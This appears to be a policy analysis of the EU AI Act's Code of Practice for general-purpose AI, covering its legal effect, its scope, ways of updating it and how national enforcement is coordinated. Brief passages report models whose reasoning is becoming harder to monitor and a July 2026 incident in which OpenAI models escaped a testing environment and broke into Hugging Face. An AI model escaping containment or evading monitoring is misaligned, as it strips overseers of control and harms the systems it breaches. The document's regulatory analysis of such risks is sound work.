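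The Court relied on that judgment in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024). Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, partly to protect the standards bodies' copyright. The Court held that an overriding public interest justified disclosure, because people must be able to read the rules the law applies to them.

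Ebers predicts that the Court would treat the Code as part of EU law too. This is plausible, because the Commission organised the drafting and its assessment made the Code usable for compliance. But unlike harmonised standards, the Code doesn't give a presumption of conformity. That presumption was an important part of the Court's reasoning in 2016, and the Omnibus has made the difference explicit, so the outcome is less certain than Ebers suggests. If he is right, national courts could ask the Court of Justice what the Code's terms mean. Public access isn't an issue, because the Code is free to read online.

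A company could get a court to examine the Code even if it isn't part of EU law. In *FBF v ACPR* (2021), the French banking federation objected to the European Banking Authority's guidelines on how banks should design and monitor retail products. The French supervisor had announced that it would follow them. The Court of Justice held that nobody could bring a direct action to annul the guidelines, because they weren't binding, but that a national court could still ask it whether they were valid. It then checked whether the authority had stayed within the powers the legislature gave it, and found that it had.

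A dispute over the Code would take a different route, because the Commission supervises model providers directly. A provider would wait for a decision against it, such as a fine, and challenge it in the EU courts. It could then argue that the Commission had used the Code to demand more than Article 55 requires. If the judges followed *FBF*, the Commission couldn't defeat that argument just by saying the Code is voluntary.

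### Did the Code ask for too much?

Ebers thought the third draft demanded more than the Act. In his view, a code may clarify existing duties but not create new ones, however reasonable. He gave three examples, and their outcomes in the final text differed.

| Measure in the third draft | In the final Code | Possible basis in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain an outside assessment of systemic risks before release | Narrowed: outside evaluators test the model, with exceptions | Article 55 requires evaluations without mentioning outsiders; the preamble mentions "independent external testing" as appropriate |
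| Check whether protected content that others collected came from a crawler (a program that copies web pages) that obeyed websites' instructions | Dropped | Weak: Article 53 requires a copyright policy but doesn't mention checks on others' crawlers |
| Reduce the risk that products built on the model repeatedly produce material that infringes copyright | Kept, with changes | Article 53 requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law but doesn't mention a model's output |

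Ebers overstated his case on outside evaluators when he wrote that the Act called only for adversarial testing, because its preamble expressly allows independent outsiders to do some of that testing. The Code's drafters turned this option into a general rule with exceptions, which is a demanding reading of the Act but has a basis in the text. The copyright measure on output is harder to defend because it concerns what happens in other firms' products. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) counts five copyright measures among the 40 in the final Code, so this one is a small part of the whole.

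The European Commission rejects the criticism entirely, arguing that the Code imposes no obligations and doesn't extend those in the Act. This is formally correct, since nobody has to sign. But the Commission also suggests that non-signatories compare their measures with the Code, so a measure in the Code that goes beyond the Act can still affect a company that never signed. The Commission's position would be stronger if it accepted that non-signatories may leave out any measure with no basis in Article 53 or 55.

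The technology industry also objected to the final version. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, said that it still imposed a "disproportionate burden", according to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act’s Provisions* (2025). The law firm Paul, Weiss, however, noted that the drafters had cut much of the detail on what companies should put in their systemic risk frameworks and relied more on general principles. That makes the Code less likely to go beyond the Act, but leaves companies less sure how to comply.

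### Or too little?

In March 2025, eight politicians who had negotiated the Act made the opposite complaint in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They objected that the third draft made it voluntary to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy, and asked her to reject the Code if necessary. Five of the eight were sitting members of the European Parliament, two were former members, and the other was Carme Artigas, who had led the negotiations for the Council as a Spanish minister.

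Their argument relied on the definition of systemic risk, which includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. They said that a model's capabilities help determine whether it belongs in the regulated category, but that the provider of any model in that category must assess all the systemic risks it poses, including those that have little to do with advanced capabilities. In their view, the drafters had confused the test for entering the category with the list of risks to assess.

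They also made a constitutional argument, citing a 2012 case in which the Court of Justice annulled EU rules on patrolling sea borders. The Court held that essential political choices belong to the legislature and can't be left to an implementing measure. Ebers relied on much the same principle to argue that the draft was too strict.

The text of the Act only partly supports the negotiators. Its definition of systemic risk names fundamental rights, so a code that treated them as optional would be hard to reconcile with it. But the definition also requires a systemic risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which gives the drafters a reason to leave out harms that much weaker models cause just as easily. Judges would also give more weight to those words than to what negotiators later said they had meant, especially as the final talks were private.

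The final Code partly addressed the complaint by requiring signatories to at least consider risks to fundamental rights and to society, although these aren't among the four compulsory risks. This seems compatible with the Act, provided the AI Office is willing to challenge a company that always reaches the conclusion most convenient for itself.

### The British alternative

British workplace safety law gives codes a stronger effect without making them binding. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 sets general duties, such as ensuring employees' safety "so far as is reasonably practicable". The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), can approve a code of practice that explains how to meet these duties, whether the code was written by HSE or by others. It must first consult the bodies concerned and get a government minister's consent.

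Breaking an approved code isn't an offence in itself. But if the HSE prosecutes an employer for breaching a duty and proves that the employer didn't follow a relevant part of the code, the court must treat the breach as proved on that point, unless the employer shows that it met the duty in some other way.

For example, the approved code on legionella, a bacterium that spreads through water systems and can cause fatal pneumonia, calls for a written scheme to control the risk. If a hotel has no scheme, the prosecutor can prove that easily and doesn't have to explain to the court what good control of legionella looks like. The hotel can still defend itself by showing that its own method controlled the risk equally well.

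| Text | If a company follows it | If a company departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | The law presumes compliance with the duties the standard covers | It must show compliance in another way |
| The EU Code | It has evidence of compliance, which the Commission weighs | It must show compliance in another way |
| EU common rules | It satisfies binding rules | It breaches binding rules |
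| UK approved code | The HSE regards it as doing enough on the points covered | In a prosecution, the court treats the breach as proved unless the company shows that it complied otherwise |

The EU and British systems both expect a company that departs from a code to explain itself. But the British code applies to every employer covered by the duty, whether or not it has agreed to the text, and British law specifies what happens in court if the explanation fails. The AI Act requires non-signatories to demonstrate other adequate means of compliance but does not specify what the Commission must still prove before it can fine them.

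A rule on the British model would help the AI Office with its hardest task. If a developer skipped outside evaluation, the Office could point to the omission, and the developer would have to show that its own testing was just as good. The rule would help less with measures that require whatever is "appropriate", because the Office would first have to prove that the developer had departed from the Code.

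It would also give the drafters' choices more weight, including over companies that rejected them. It would need to rest on a firmer public decision than the assessment of August 2025. In Britain, a minister has to consent to each code. The EU's nearest equivalent was the committee vote on general validity, which the Omnibus abolished.

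## Keeping the rules up to date

The Code that the Commission and the AI Board found adequate in August 2025 was written for the models of that summer. The safety chapter's drafters named three of them in a statement that accompanied the final text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since overtaken all three, but the Code's wording has not changed.

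### How fast the rules age

The Code took just over nine months from its opening plenary to publication, and the Commission has promised to review it at least every two years. One way to compare these periods with AI progress is the "time horizon", a measure devised by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to models. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the model completes half of the time.

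If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) over *t* months. With a doubling time of four months, it grew about fivefold during the 9.3 months in which the experts drafted the Code (2^(9.3/4)), and it would grow 64-fold in the 24 months between two reviews (2^(24/4)).

The doubling time is uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put it at 89 days measured from 2024 and about 196 days measured from 2019. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) both put it close to four months. The Institute's estimate used the stricter horizon at which models succeed 80 percent of the time.

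| Doubling time | Growth during drafting | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 9-fold | About 295-fold |
| 4 months | 5-fold | 64-fold |
| 196 days | Nearly 3-fold | 13-fold |

The figure of 64 could therefore be wrong by a factor of almost five in either direction. Even the slowest trend in the table produces a large change between reviews.

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how fast frontier AI is changing, but less than a year after the Code came out, its tasks were no longer hard enough to measure the newest models reliably. METR's January table gave GPT-5, released a month after the Code, a horizon of 214 minutes. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. In May it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", or about four and a half times GPT-5's January figure. But METR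 also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and it called its June results for another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, not robust.

A longer time horizon doesn't make a model proportionally more dangerous, and some rules go out of date faster than others. The five-day deadline for reporting a theft of model weights works equally well whatever the model can do, but rules about testing go out of date much sooner. The Code suggests 20 business days for most evaluations, or 160 working hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, models will go from handling 16-hour tasks to 160-hour tasks in about 13 months. Timing one person on a single 160-hour task would take an evaluator the whole 20 days.

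### What changes without an amendment

The drafters tried to limit how much of the code would need formal revision. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) explained that a "future-proof" code can refer to sources that others keep current, such as incident databases, risk registers, standards and AI Office guidance.

The final safety chapter requires signatories to take into account relevant information from the AI Office, the scientific panel that advises it, and other initiatives that the Office endorses for this purpose when they list a model's possible risks. If the panel published a warning about a new kind of risk, signatories would have to consider it even if the Code had not been amended. The requirement to use the "state of the art" also becomes stricter without an amendment as researchers develop better methods.

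The companies' own documents also have shorter review periods than the Code.

| Document | Regular review | Events that require an earlier one |
|---|---|---|
| Model Report | Every six months for a company's most capable models on the market | The case for releasing the model no longer holds, for example because the model has new tools or researchers have found better tests |
| Safety and Security Framework | Every 12 months | The Framework may no longer be adequate, for example because safeguards have weakened or a serious incident has occurred |
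| The Code | At least every two years | None specified |

A company can skip the six-monthly update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if it counts as similarly safe to an earlier model. If the company deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its case for release, it must finish the new assessment before it releases the change.

Samwald and colleagues included incidents and near misses involving "similar models" among the events that can require an update to either document. An accident at one developer can therefore oblige its competitors to re-examine their own safety policies. This is faster than waiting for the AI Office to amend the Code, though each competitor decides whether the accident is relevant.

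Model Reports should also give the AI Office early notice that the Code is becoming outdated. Companies must report developments that materially change the risk landscape, such as a new way of improving models or chains of thought that are harder for people to read. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and developers monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

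These mechanisms keep the methods current, but only an amendment to the text can change the Code's basic choices, including the list of four compulsory risks, the exemptions from external testing and when the AI Office receives a report.

### Who can amend the Code

The safety chapter has no amendment procedure. The European Commission says only that the AI Office may facilitate updates in response to new technology, changes in the risks, or experience with applying the Act. The Office may also propose a streamlined procedure and issue guidance. It will share any new text with the signatories and invite them to sign it.

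Companies must sign each revision anew, so each one is a fresh negotiation. A company that prefers the 2025 text to its successor can decline to sign, and the Commission hasn't explained what would happen then. It could probably pressure the company by finding the old text no longer adequate, which would end the company's right to rely on it. But a revision that drove away two or three frontier developers would leave the Code weaker, even if every measure in it had improved.

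The drafters foresaw some of this and, in their statement, urged the Commission to present an updating mechanism together with the Code. The mechanism would include regular reviews, perhaps every two years, that were less elaborate than the original drafting, with continuous guidance from the AI Office in between. It would also allow emergency updates that took effect immediately in "very rare and exceptional cases".

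The Commission accepted the two-year interval and the idea of guidance, but it published the Code without a mechanism for updating it or any provision for emergencies. Immediate updates would be hard to reconcile with the need for companies to sign. When they sign, companies could agree to follow emergency changes for a limited period, such as six months, while they decide whether to accept them permanently.

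The drafters also wanted the AI Office to have a foresight unit, staffed by people with a strong record of technical work on frontier models. They had observed that the Office's staff constantly faced urgent deadlines, so following the latest developments was "nobody's job". The mechanism for updating the rules depends on someone noticing that an update is needed.

The Commission can change the 10^25 FLOP threshold in Article 51 by delegated act, without asking any company to sign anything, but this doesn't guarantee that it will. The drafters assumed that the safety chapter would apply to between 5 and 15 providers. In July 2025, Prović put the number of models above the threshold at approximately 33, and the drafters cited estimates that there would be hundreds within a few years. A year later, the Commission had not changed the threshold.

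### What the Commission had done by late 2026

In September 2026 the European Commission's page on the Code still offered the July 2025 text. The Commission doesn't appear to have opened a formal review by the end of November. The two years end on 10 July 2027 if counted from publication.

Guidance on how to interpret the rules has come faster than amendments to them. The taskforce of signatories, which the AI Office chairs, held its fourth meeting on 17 July 2026. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the Office explained how companies can use data on real-world use of a model to assess its risks. The participants also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which allow a developer to exceed the usual limits of its safety policy because a competitor has already released something potentially unsafe. The Office said companies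 should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The European Commission's report on Commitment 8, published on 28 October, also added detail through interpretation.

This method is quick because nobody has to sign anything, but it has little legal force and is harder for the public to follow than a new draft. If someone states in a taskforce meeting that a clause is for "exceptional circumstances", a company can still argue that its circumstances are exceptional.

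The Commission has also added people to monitor the technology. It appointed the members of the scientific panel in June 2026. In November, the AI Board and the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents outside interests, each received a review of technological developments. The Forum's version covered capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. These briefings provide part of what a foresight unit would, but there are still few specialists to act on them. The drafters had recommended 100 people for the AI Office's safety unit, but it has only about 40, according to New York Times reporting cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

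In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It was unclear whether the Act could be enforced in this case, because it generally exempts tests done before a model's release.

Ten months earlier, in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, Torchio and Goodger (2025) had criticised the Code for a related gap, which lets companies wait until release before sending their full reports. They warned that the AI Office might then learn of a dangerous new ability too late. They wanted the next review to require interim reports before deployment, restore whistleblower protections that the drafters had dropped, and expand the list of risks.

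The Commission responded to the incident by sending requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October, about three months after the breach, and then helped the AI Office write the requests. They covered every case in which a model had breached containment and what the companies had changed as a result, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, called the Commission's working methods unsuited to such fast-changing developments.

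A faster review of the Code would have solved only part of the problem. Signatories could agree to report earlier, but a voluntary code can't extend the Act to testing that the legislators exempted. The Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to cover that testing.

### The Lamfalussy process

EU financial regulation has the most developed system for deciding which of these levels a change belongs to. In 2000, finance ministers asked a group chaired by Alexandre Lamfalussy, a Belgian economist and central banker, to examine how the EU regulated securities markets. The group's February 2001 report called the system too slow and too rigid. A directive on takeover bids, proposed in 1989, still wasn't law. Legislators also put technical detail into directives, so changing a detail required the agreement of the Parliament and the Council.

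The group proposed to divide the work into four levels:

1. The Parliament and the Council adopt a framework law that contains the main principles and says which details others should fill in.
2. The Commission adopts binding technical rules, with advice from securities regulators and a vote by a committee of member states.
3. National supervisors agree on guidance so that they apply the rules in the same way.
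4. The Commission checks that member states comply and can take them to court.

The Market Abuse Directive, which covers insider trading and market manipulation, was among the first laws made this way. The Commission proposed it in May 2001, the legislators adopted it in January 2003, and the first technical rules followed in December 2003. The process took 31 months, most of it at the first level.

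The financial crisis then exposed a weakness at the third level. A group chaired by Jacques de Larosière, a former head of the International Monetary Fund, reported in February 2009 that the committees of national supervisors lacked the powers to settle their differences. The group recommended turning the committees into EU authorities. Three began work in January 2011: the European Banking Authority, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority.

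The reform also gave the authorities the job of drafting many of the technical rules, as "technical standards", which they submit to the Commission. If the Commission wants changes, it has to send the draft back with reasons, and the authority has six weeks to answer. The Commission adopts the most important kind of standard as delegated acts, which the Parliament or the Council can block.

The two bodies must therefore put their disagreements in writing. A reader can compare the authority's draft with the Commission's objections and the final text, which isn't possible with the Code.

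### One standard from mandate to adoption

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial firms to withstand cyberattacks and computer failures. It left many details to the EU's three financial supervisory authorities, including which policies and controls firms need to manage these risks.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 27 December 2022 | The EU publishes DORA, which sets a deadline of 17 January 2024 for the draft standard |
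| 19 June 2023 | The authorities publish a first draft for consultation |
| 11 September 2023 | The consultation closes |
| 17 January 2024 | The authorities submit the final draft |
| 13 March 2024 | The Commission adopts the standard |
| 25 June 2024 | The EU publishes it, after the period for objections |
| 17 January 2025 | Firms have to comply |

Although the authorities met their deadline and nobody blocked the standard, it was published 18 months after the law. A time horizon that doubles every four months would grow about 23-fold in that period. The experts who wrote the Code were faster, taking just under a year.

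A disagreement between the bodies delayed another standard under the same law, which covered firms whose computer suppliers use subcontractors. The authorities submitted their draft in July 2024. The Commission rejected it on 21 January 2025, four days after DORA began to apply, because some of the requirements for monitoring the chain of subcontractors exceeded the mandate in the law. The authorities accepted the objection, and the Commission adopted a shorter version in March. It took effect on 22 July 2025, six months after firms had to start complying with the law.

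The Commission's objection resembles Martin Ebers's complaint that the Code goes further than the AI Act. In finance, the procedure dealt with the objection before the standard took effect, but a court may have to settle the dispute over the Code after the Commission has already fined someone.

### How detail accumulates

The Lamfalussy process made it easier to write technical rules, and the EU then wrote many of them. The financial laws adopted in the legislative term that ended in 2024 contain about 430 mandates or powers for second-level acts. In a letter of 1 October 2025 to the supervisory authorities, the Commission's financial services department classed 115 of these acts as non-essential and said the Commission wouldn't adopt them before October 2027.

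More than a quarter of the planned detail could therefore wait at least two years without, in the department's view, preventing the laws from working. Asking for that detail had probably seemed easy, because legislators who can't agree on a point can instruct an authority to develop a standard on it. This lets them finish the law but leaves the cost to the authority and the firms. Each mandate may be reasonable by itself, but firms have to comply with all of them.

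The postponement of 115 acts is some evidence that the system can correct itself, and the letter doesn't show that the other acts are useless. But the correction came from the executive, when a department of the Commission decided that many of the rules the Parliament and the Council had asked for could wait. In AI, where companies and foreign governments press the Commission to be lenient, the same discretion could delay an important rule.

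The Code has so far avoided this kind of growth, partly because companies can refuse to sign a longer text, but that limit does not apply to guidance. The checklist for Measure 8.1 is helpful, but if the Commission produced one for every measure in the chapter, signatories could face far more detail than they agreed to in 2025.

### The four levels applied to frontier AI

The most useful idea to borrow from the Lamfalussy process is to sort requirements by how often they need to change and who should be accountable for them.

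| Level | What would belong there | What the EU has now |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Framework law | Duties, fines, the harms that count as systemic risks and how much risk is acceptable | The AI Act, which leaves the last point open and defines the harms only broadly |
| 2. Binding technical rules | Details that change slowly, such as incident deadlines, the contents of reports and outside evaluators' access | Delegated acts on the compute threshold and on documentation; common rules if the Code fails |
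| 3. Guidance | Details that change quickly, such as elicitation methods, safety margins and types of attacker | The Code, the Commission's guidelines and the taskforce |
| 4. Enforcement | Supervision of each provider | The AI Office, which can request information and, if that isn't enough, evaluate a model itself |

The Code doesn't fit neatly into one row because it is as detailed as a second-level rule but isn't binding, and it mixes items that will last for years with others that may be obsolete in months. Separating the two would let the AI Office update its advice on elicitation every few months without changing the incident deadlines.

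Moving the slower items to the second level would need a new law, because the Commission can't impose common rules while a code is working well.

The analogy with finance is also imperfect. Lamfalussy's levels were meant to help many national supervisors apply the same rules to thousands of firms. Frontier AI has only a handful of providers and one supervisor, so a letter from the AI Office to each company can sometimes be enough. At the fourth level, the Commission mainly enforces the rules against member states in finance, whereas in AI it supervises the companies directly.

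EU AI regulation also has no counterpart to ESMA. The AI Office belongs to the Commission, so the same institution would draft, adopt and enforce a technical rule. The scientific panel could write the drafts instead, which would recreate the written exchange used in finance. Its members currently only support enforcement, and to draft rules they would need staff and probably a clearer legal mandate.

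A more serious difference is that banking rules rest on better knowledge. Bank supervisors have decades of data on which loans fail, whereas evaluators of frontier models rely on tests that can become too easy within a year. A binding standard on how to run those tests could be obsolete before it took effect. A second level would make the stable parts of the Code enforceable against companies such as Meta that haven't signed, but it wouldn't help the EU keep up with the technology.

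### When to reopen a rule

Regulators have four main ways to decide when a rule needs another look.

| Method | What starts the revision | Main advantage | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed review | A date | Companies can plan for it | The rule goes stale between reviews |
| Event-triggered review | An incident or a finding | It responds to real change | Nobody declares that the event has happened |
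| Urgent implementing act | The Commission's judgement that it can't wait | It takes effect at once | The Commission uses it to avoid scrutiny |
| Expiry date | The rule lapses unless someone renews it | Someone has to justify keeping the rule | It lapses with nothing to replace it |

Reviews at fixed intervals are the easiest to organise, and they prevent a regulator from forgetting a rule altogether. But the right interval is hard to choose. If the AI Office reviewed the Code every four months, it would be negotiating all the time, and companies would hesitate to invest in procedures that might soon change. Two years is tolerable for governance and reporting but much too long for evaluations.

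An event trigger can cover the gap if it is precise enough. Under the Commission's current wording, the AI Office "may" respond to changes in technology or risk, so it is free to do nothing. A capability score would be more objective, but relying on one is risky. METR can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so a rule that required a review once models passed 32 hours might never take effect.

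A formal warning from the scientific panel would be a better trigger. The AI Office could be required to state publicly within 30 days whether the Code needs to change and why. A serious incident involving a signatory's model could start the same 30-day period. Under such a rule, the Office would have had to say before the end of the summer whether the Code needed to change after the Hugging Face breach.

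The fastest option is an urgent implementing act, which the Commission can adopt without first consulting the committee of member states if the underlying law allows it. The act normally lasts no more than six months. The Commission must show it to the committee within 14 days and, under the stricter examination procedure, repeal it if the committee votes against it. But the AI Act, as first adopted, refers only to the ordinary procedure, so the legislators would have to add this power.

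Most emergencies may not require a rule change. When a single model is dangerous, the Commission can act against its provider under the existing rules. An urgent act would be useful if every provider had to do something new at once, for example because researchers had discovered a way to remove the safeguards from all current models.

Financial regulators have changed a rule quickly through a nearly ordinary procedure. During the 2022 energy crisis, power companies struggled to find enough cash to guarantee their trades. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, submitted an amendment on 14 October to let them use bank guarantees instead. The Commission adopted it a week later, and it took effect on 29 November for 12 months. The speed depended on an existing standard that ESMA could amend, staff who understood it, and firms that wanted the change. An emergency rule that imposed costs on AI developers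 would meet more resistance.

The 12-month limit made that amendment easier to accept, and longer expiry dates can also force a regulator to evaluate its rules. The Commission's regulation exempting many agreements between suppliers and distributors from a ban in competition law expired on 31 May 2022, after 12 years. The Commission began evaluating it in 2018 and adopted the replacement three weeks before the deadline.

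An expiry date for the whole Code would be risky. If negotiations ran late, as they did in 2025, signatories would lose their route to compliance, and a company that disliked the new draft could gain by stalling. Expiry dates would suit individual numbers better, most of all the 10^25 threshold. If that threshold had been set to lapse two years after the Act entered into force, the Commission would have had to defend, change or abandon it by August 2026. Without a threshold, the Commission could still have placed models in the systemic-risk category one at a time.

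## Making national regulators act alike

The same rule can have different effects in two countries if their regulators apply it differently. Under the Act, the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, but national "market surveillance authorities" supervise most of the AI systems that firms build on them, such as a chatbot that advises benefit claimants or a program that sorts job applications. These authorities check products on the market and can order firms to withdraw them.

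### Why one rulebook produces different results

Lack of money is one cause of uneven enforcement. Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament, warned that "most member states are almost broke" and are losing AI specialists to companies that pay far more, according to PYMNTS's *EU Member States Face Funding Shortages to Enforce AI Act*. He said authorities need experts to understand what companies tell them. An authority without such experts will probably accept a company's description of its system where a better-staffed one would ask for the test data.

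Authorities also interpret the same law differently. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for about four weeks. No other EU authority issued such an order, although all were applying the GDPR to the same product.

Some differences are political. Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule* reports that Hungary introduced a law allowing facial recognition to monitor Pride events, a use that legal experts say the AI Act prohibits. To enforce the prohibition, a Hungarian authority would have to act against its own state.

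Companies can also choose their regulator when the law puts one country's authority in charge of a firm's business across the EU. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads cross-border cases, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads those against Meta and Google. In finance, a licence from one member state can serve as a "passport" that lets a firm operate in the others. A country that attracts such firms gains jobs and tax revenue, which gives its regulator a reason to be lenient.

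The AI Act leaves companies less room to avoid enforcement by settling in a lenient country. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted in tportal's *Stižu nove obveze i kazne*, pointed out that national authorities have jurisdiction over every product that enters the EU market, so they can act against companies based elsewhere. But she expected fines to vary considerably, because member states set their own penalty rules within the Act's limits.

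### Guidelines, peer reviews and joint investigations

EU financial regulation has the widest set of tools for supervisory convergence. The mildest is a guideline with a duty to comply or explain. When the European Banking Authority (EBA) or ESMA issues one, each national regulator has two months to say whether it complies or intends to. A regulator that refuses must give reasons, and the EU authority publishes the refusal. In 2016 the UK's two main financial regulators accepted the EBA's guidelines on bankers' pay except for the requirement to apply a bonus cap to every firm, including small ones. The EBA couldn't force them to comply, but firms knew where British practice differed.

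In a peer review, staff from the EU authority and other national regulators examine how a regulator does its job. The payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020, after admitting that €1.9 billion on its books probably didn't exist. The Commission asked ESMA to examine how Germany had supervised the company's financial reporting. ESMA published its review on 3 November 2020. It found weaknesses in the monitoring of the market, in the examination of Wirecard's accounts, and in the independence of the German regulator, BaFin, from companies and the government. Germany reformed its system in 2021.

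The review took four months, which is fast, but it came after investors had lost their money. ESMA had also missed an earlier chance to challenge BaFin. In February 2019, when journalists were questioning Wirecard's accounts, BaFin banned investors from betting against the company's shares, and ESMA issued an opinion supporting the ban.

ESMA acted sooner on crypto-asset firms, which can use a licence from one member state throughout the EU. In July 2025 it published a fast-track review of Malta's regulator, which had begun licensing such firms early. The reviewers found that the regulator had adequate staff and expertise, but should have examined one firm more thoroughly, because some important issues were still unresolved when it granted the licence. ESMA published this early enough for other countries to learn from it, though the review didn't withdraw the licence.

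Joint investigations let authorities share staff and evidence. The GDPR allows officials from one country to take part in another's inspection, but authorities have rarely used this power. They more often investigate the same subject separately and compare results. In 2022, for example, 22 data protection authorities examined how public bodies use cloud services, and published a joint report in January 2023. This gives authorities a shared understanding of the problem, but each still decides what to do about it.

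### Settling disputes and disciplining a regulator

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, can settle disputes between them with a binding decision. The lead authority sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If they object and can't reach agreement with the lead authority, the EDPB decides, normally by a two-thirds majority.

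One such case began when the Austrian privacy group noyb filed complaints about Facebook and Instagram on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR started to apply.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2018 | noyb files its complaints |
| October 2021 | The Irish authority circulates a draft. It accepts that Facebook can rely on its contract with users to justify personalised advertising, and proposes a fine of €28–36 million for poor transparency |
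| December 2022 | The EDPB rejects the contract argument and requires higher fines |
| 31 December 2022 | The Irish authority fines Meta €210 million over Facebook and €180 million over Instagram |

The EDPB changed both the interpretation of the law and the size of the fine, so binding settlement works. But the case took more than four and a half years, and over three of those passed before other authorities had a draft decision to object to. The Irish authority also challenged the EDPB's instruction to investigate Meta further in court, and lost in January 2025. Developers would release several generations of models during an AI case of that length.

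The Parliament and the Council have since adopted deadlines for cross-border GDPR cases. From April 2027 the lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft, and up to 12 more in the most complex cases.

The EBA's most severe tool is a procedure against the national regulator itself, in which it can investigate whether the regulator has breached EU law and recommend a remedy. If the regulator doesn't comply, the Commission can issue a formal opinion. As a last step, the EBA can in some circumstances address a decision directly to the bank.

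The EBA used this procedure against Malta's anti-money-laundering unit in 2018. The next year it investigated the Danish and Estonian supervisors of Danske Bank, whose Estonian branch had handled about €200 billion of foreign customers' payments, many of them suspicious. EBA staff drafted a finding that the supervisors had broken EU law. The EBA's board, on which national regulators vote, rejected it in April 2019 and closed the case. Its members had a reason for restraint, since any of them could be investigated next.

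The AI Act has weaker versions of most of these tools for AI systems.

| Tool | Finance | Data protection | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | Comply or explain within two months | No general duty to explain | No general duty to explain |
| Peer review | Yes | Not in the GDPR | Voluntary, under general product-safety law |
| Joint investigations | Yes | Yes | Yes, with support from the AI Office |
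| Binding settlement | By the EU authority | By the EDPB | By the Commission, on national restrictions |
| Action against a regulator | By the EU authority | Only the Commission's ordinary court action against the member state | The same |

On paper, the EU AI Act settles disputes between national authorities quickly. An authority that restricts a risky AI system must notify the others. If another authority objects within three months, the Commission has six months from the notification to decide whether the restriction is justified. If it is, every member state must take appropriate measures against the system; if not, the authority must lift the restriction. For banned practices, authorities have 30 days to object and the Commission has 60 days from the notification to decide.

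But the procedure starts only after a regulator has acted. If a regulator ignores a dangerous system, there is no measure to dispute. Other countries can still restrict the system in their own markets, and the Commission can take the regulator's member state to court, which usually takes years.

### Who supervises what since the Omnibus

The Act as first adopted gave the AI Office power to supervise an AI system if the same provider had developed both the system and the underlying model. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council made this power exclusive and extended it to cases where different companies in the same group developed the system and the model. They also added AI systems that, regardless of who developed the model, are part of very large online platforms or search engines designated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content.

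According to the Council's announcement in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, national authorities stay responsible for law enforcement, border management, the courts, financial institutions, critical infrastructure and products covered by EU product-safety laws, such as medical devices. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees AI systems used by the EU's own institutions.

| AI system | Supervisor under the AI Act |
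|---|---|
| A developer's chatbot, built on its own model | AI Office |
| A recommendation system in a very large social network | AI Office |
| A start-up's legal assistant, built on another company's model | National authority |
| A developer's safety system for an electricity grid, built on its own model | National authority |
| A bank's credit-scoring system, built on its own model | National authority |

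This division depends more on who made a system than on how risky it is. Suppose a model developer and an unrelated start-up each sell a hiring assistant based on the same model. The AI Office supervises the developer and a national authority supervises the start-up, and the two regulators may interpret the same requirement differently. An employer that uses the developer's assistant answers to its own national authority. The Omnibus therefore reduces differences between countries but creates a new division between the AI Office and national authorities.

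The Omnibus provides for some cooperation across that boundary. A national authority that has good reason to suspect a breach by a system under the AI Office's supervision can ask the Office to assess it. The Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months, saying that it will use its powers or explaining why it won't. The Office must also pass on reports of serious incidents to the authority in the provider's country, and warn a national authority before restricting a system in that authority's market.

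In return, national authorities lose the power to act themselves against these systems under the AI Act. Four months could be too long if a system is already causing harm. Italy's order against ChatGPT came ten days after a data leak. A data protection authority could still issue such an order under the GDPR, but only over personal data.

According to the preamble to the Omnibus, even when supervision is centralised in the Commission, officials need the company's agreement to use information obtained under the AI Act to enforce the Digital Services Act, or vice versa.

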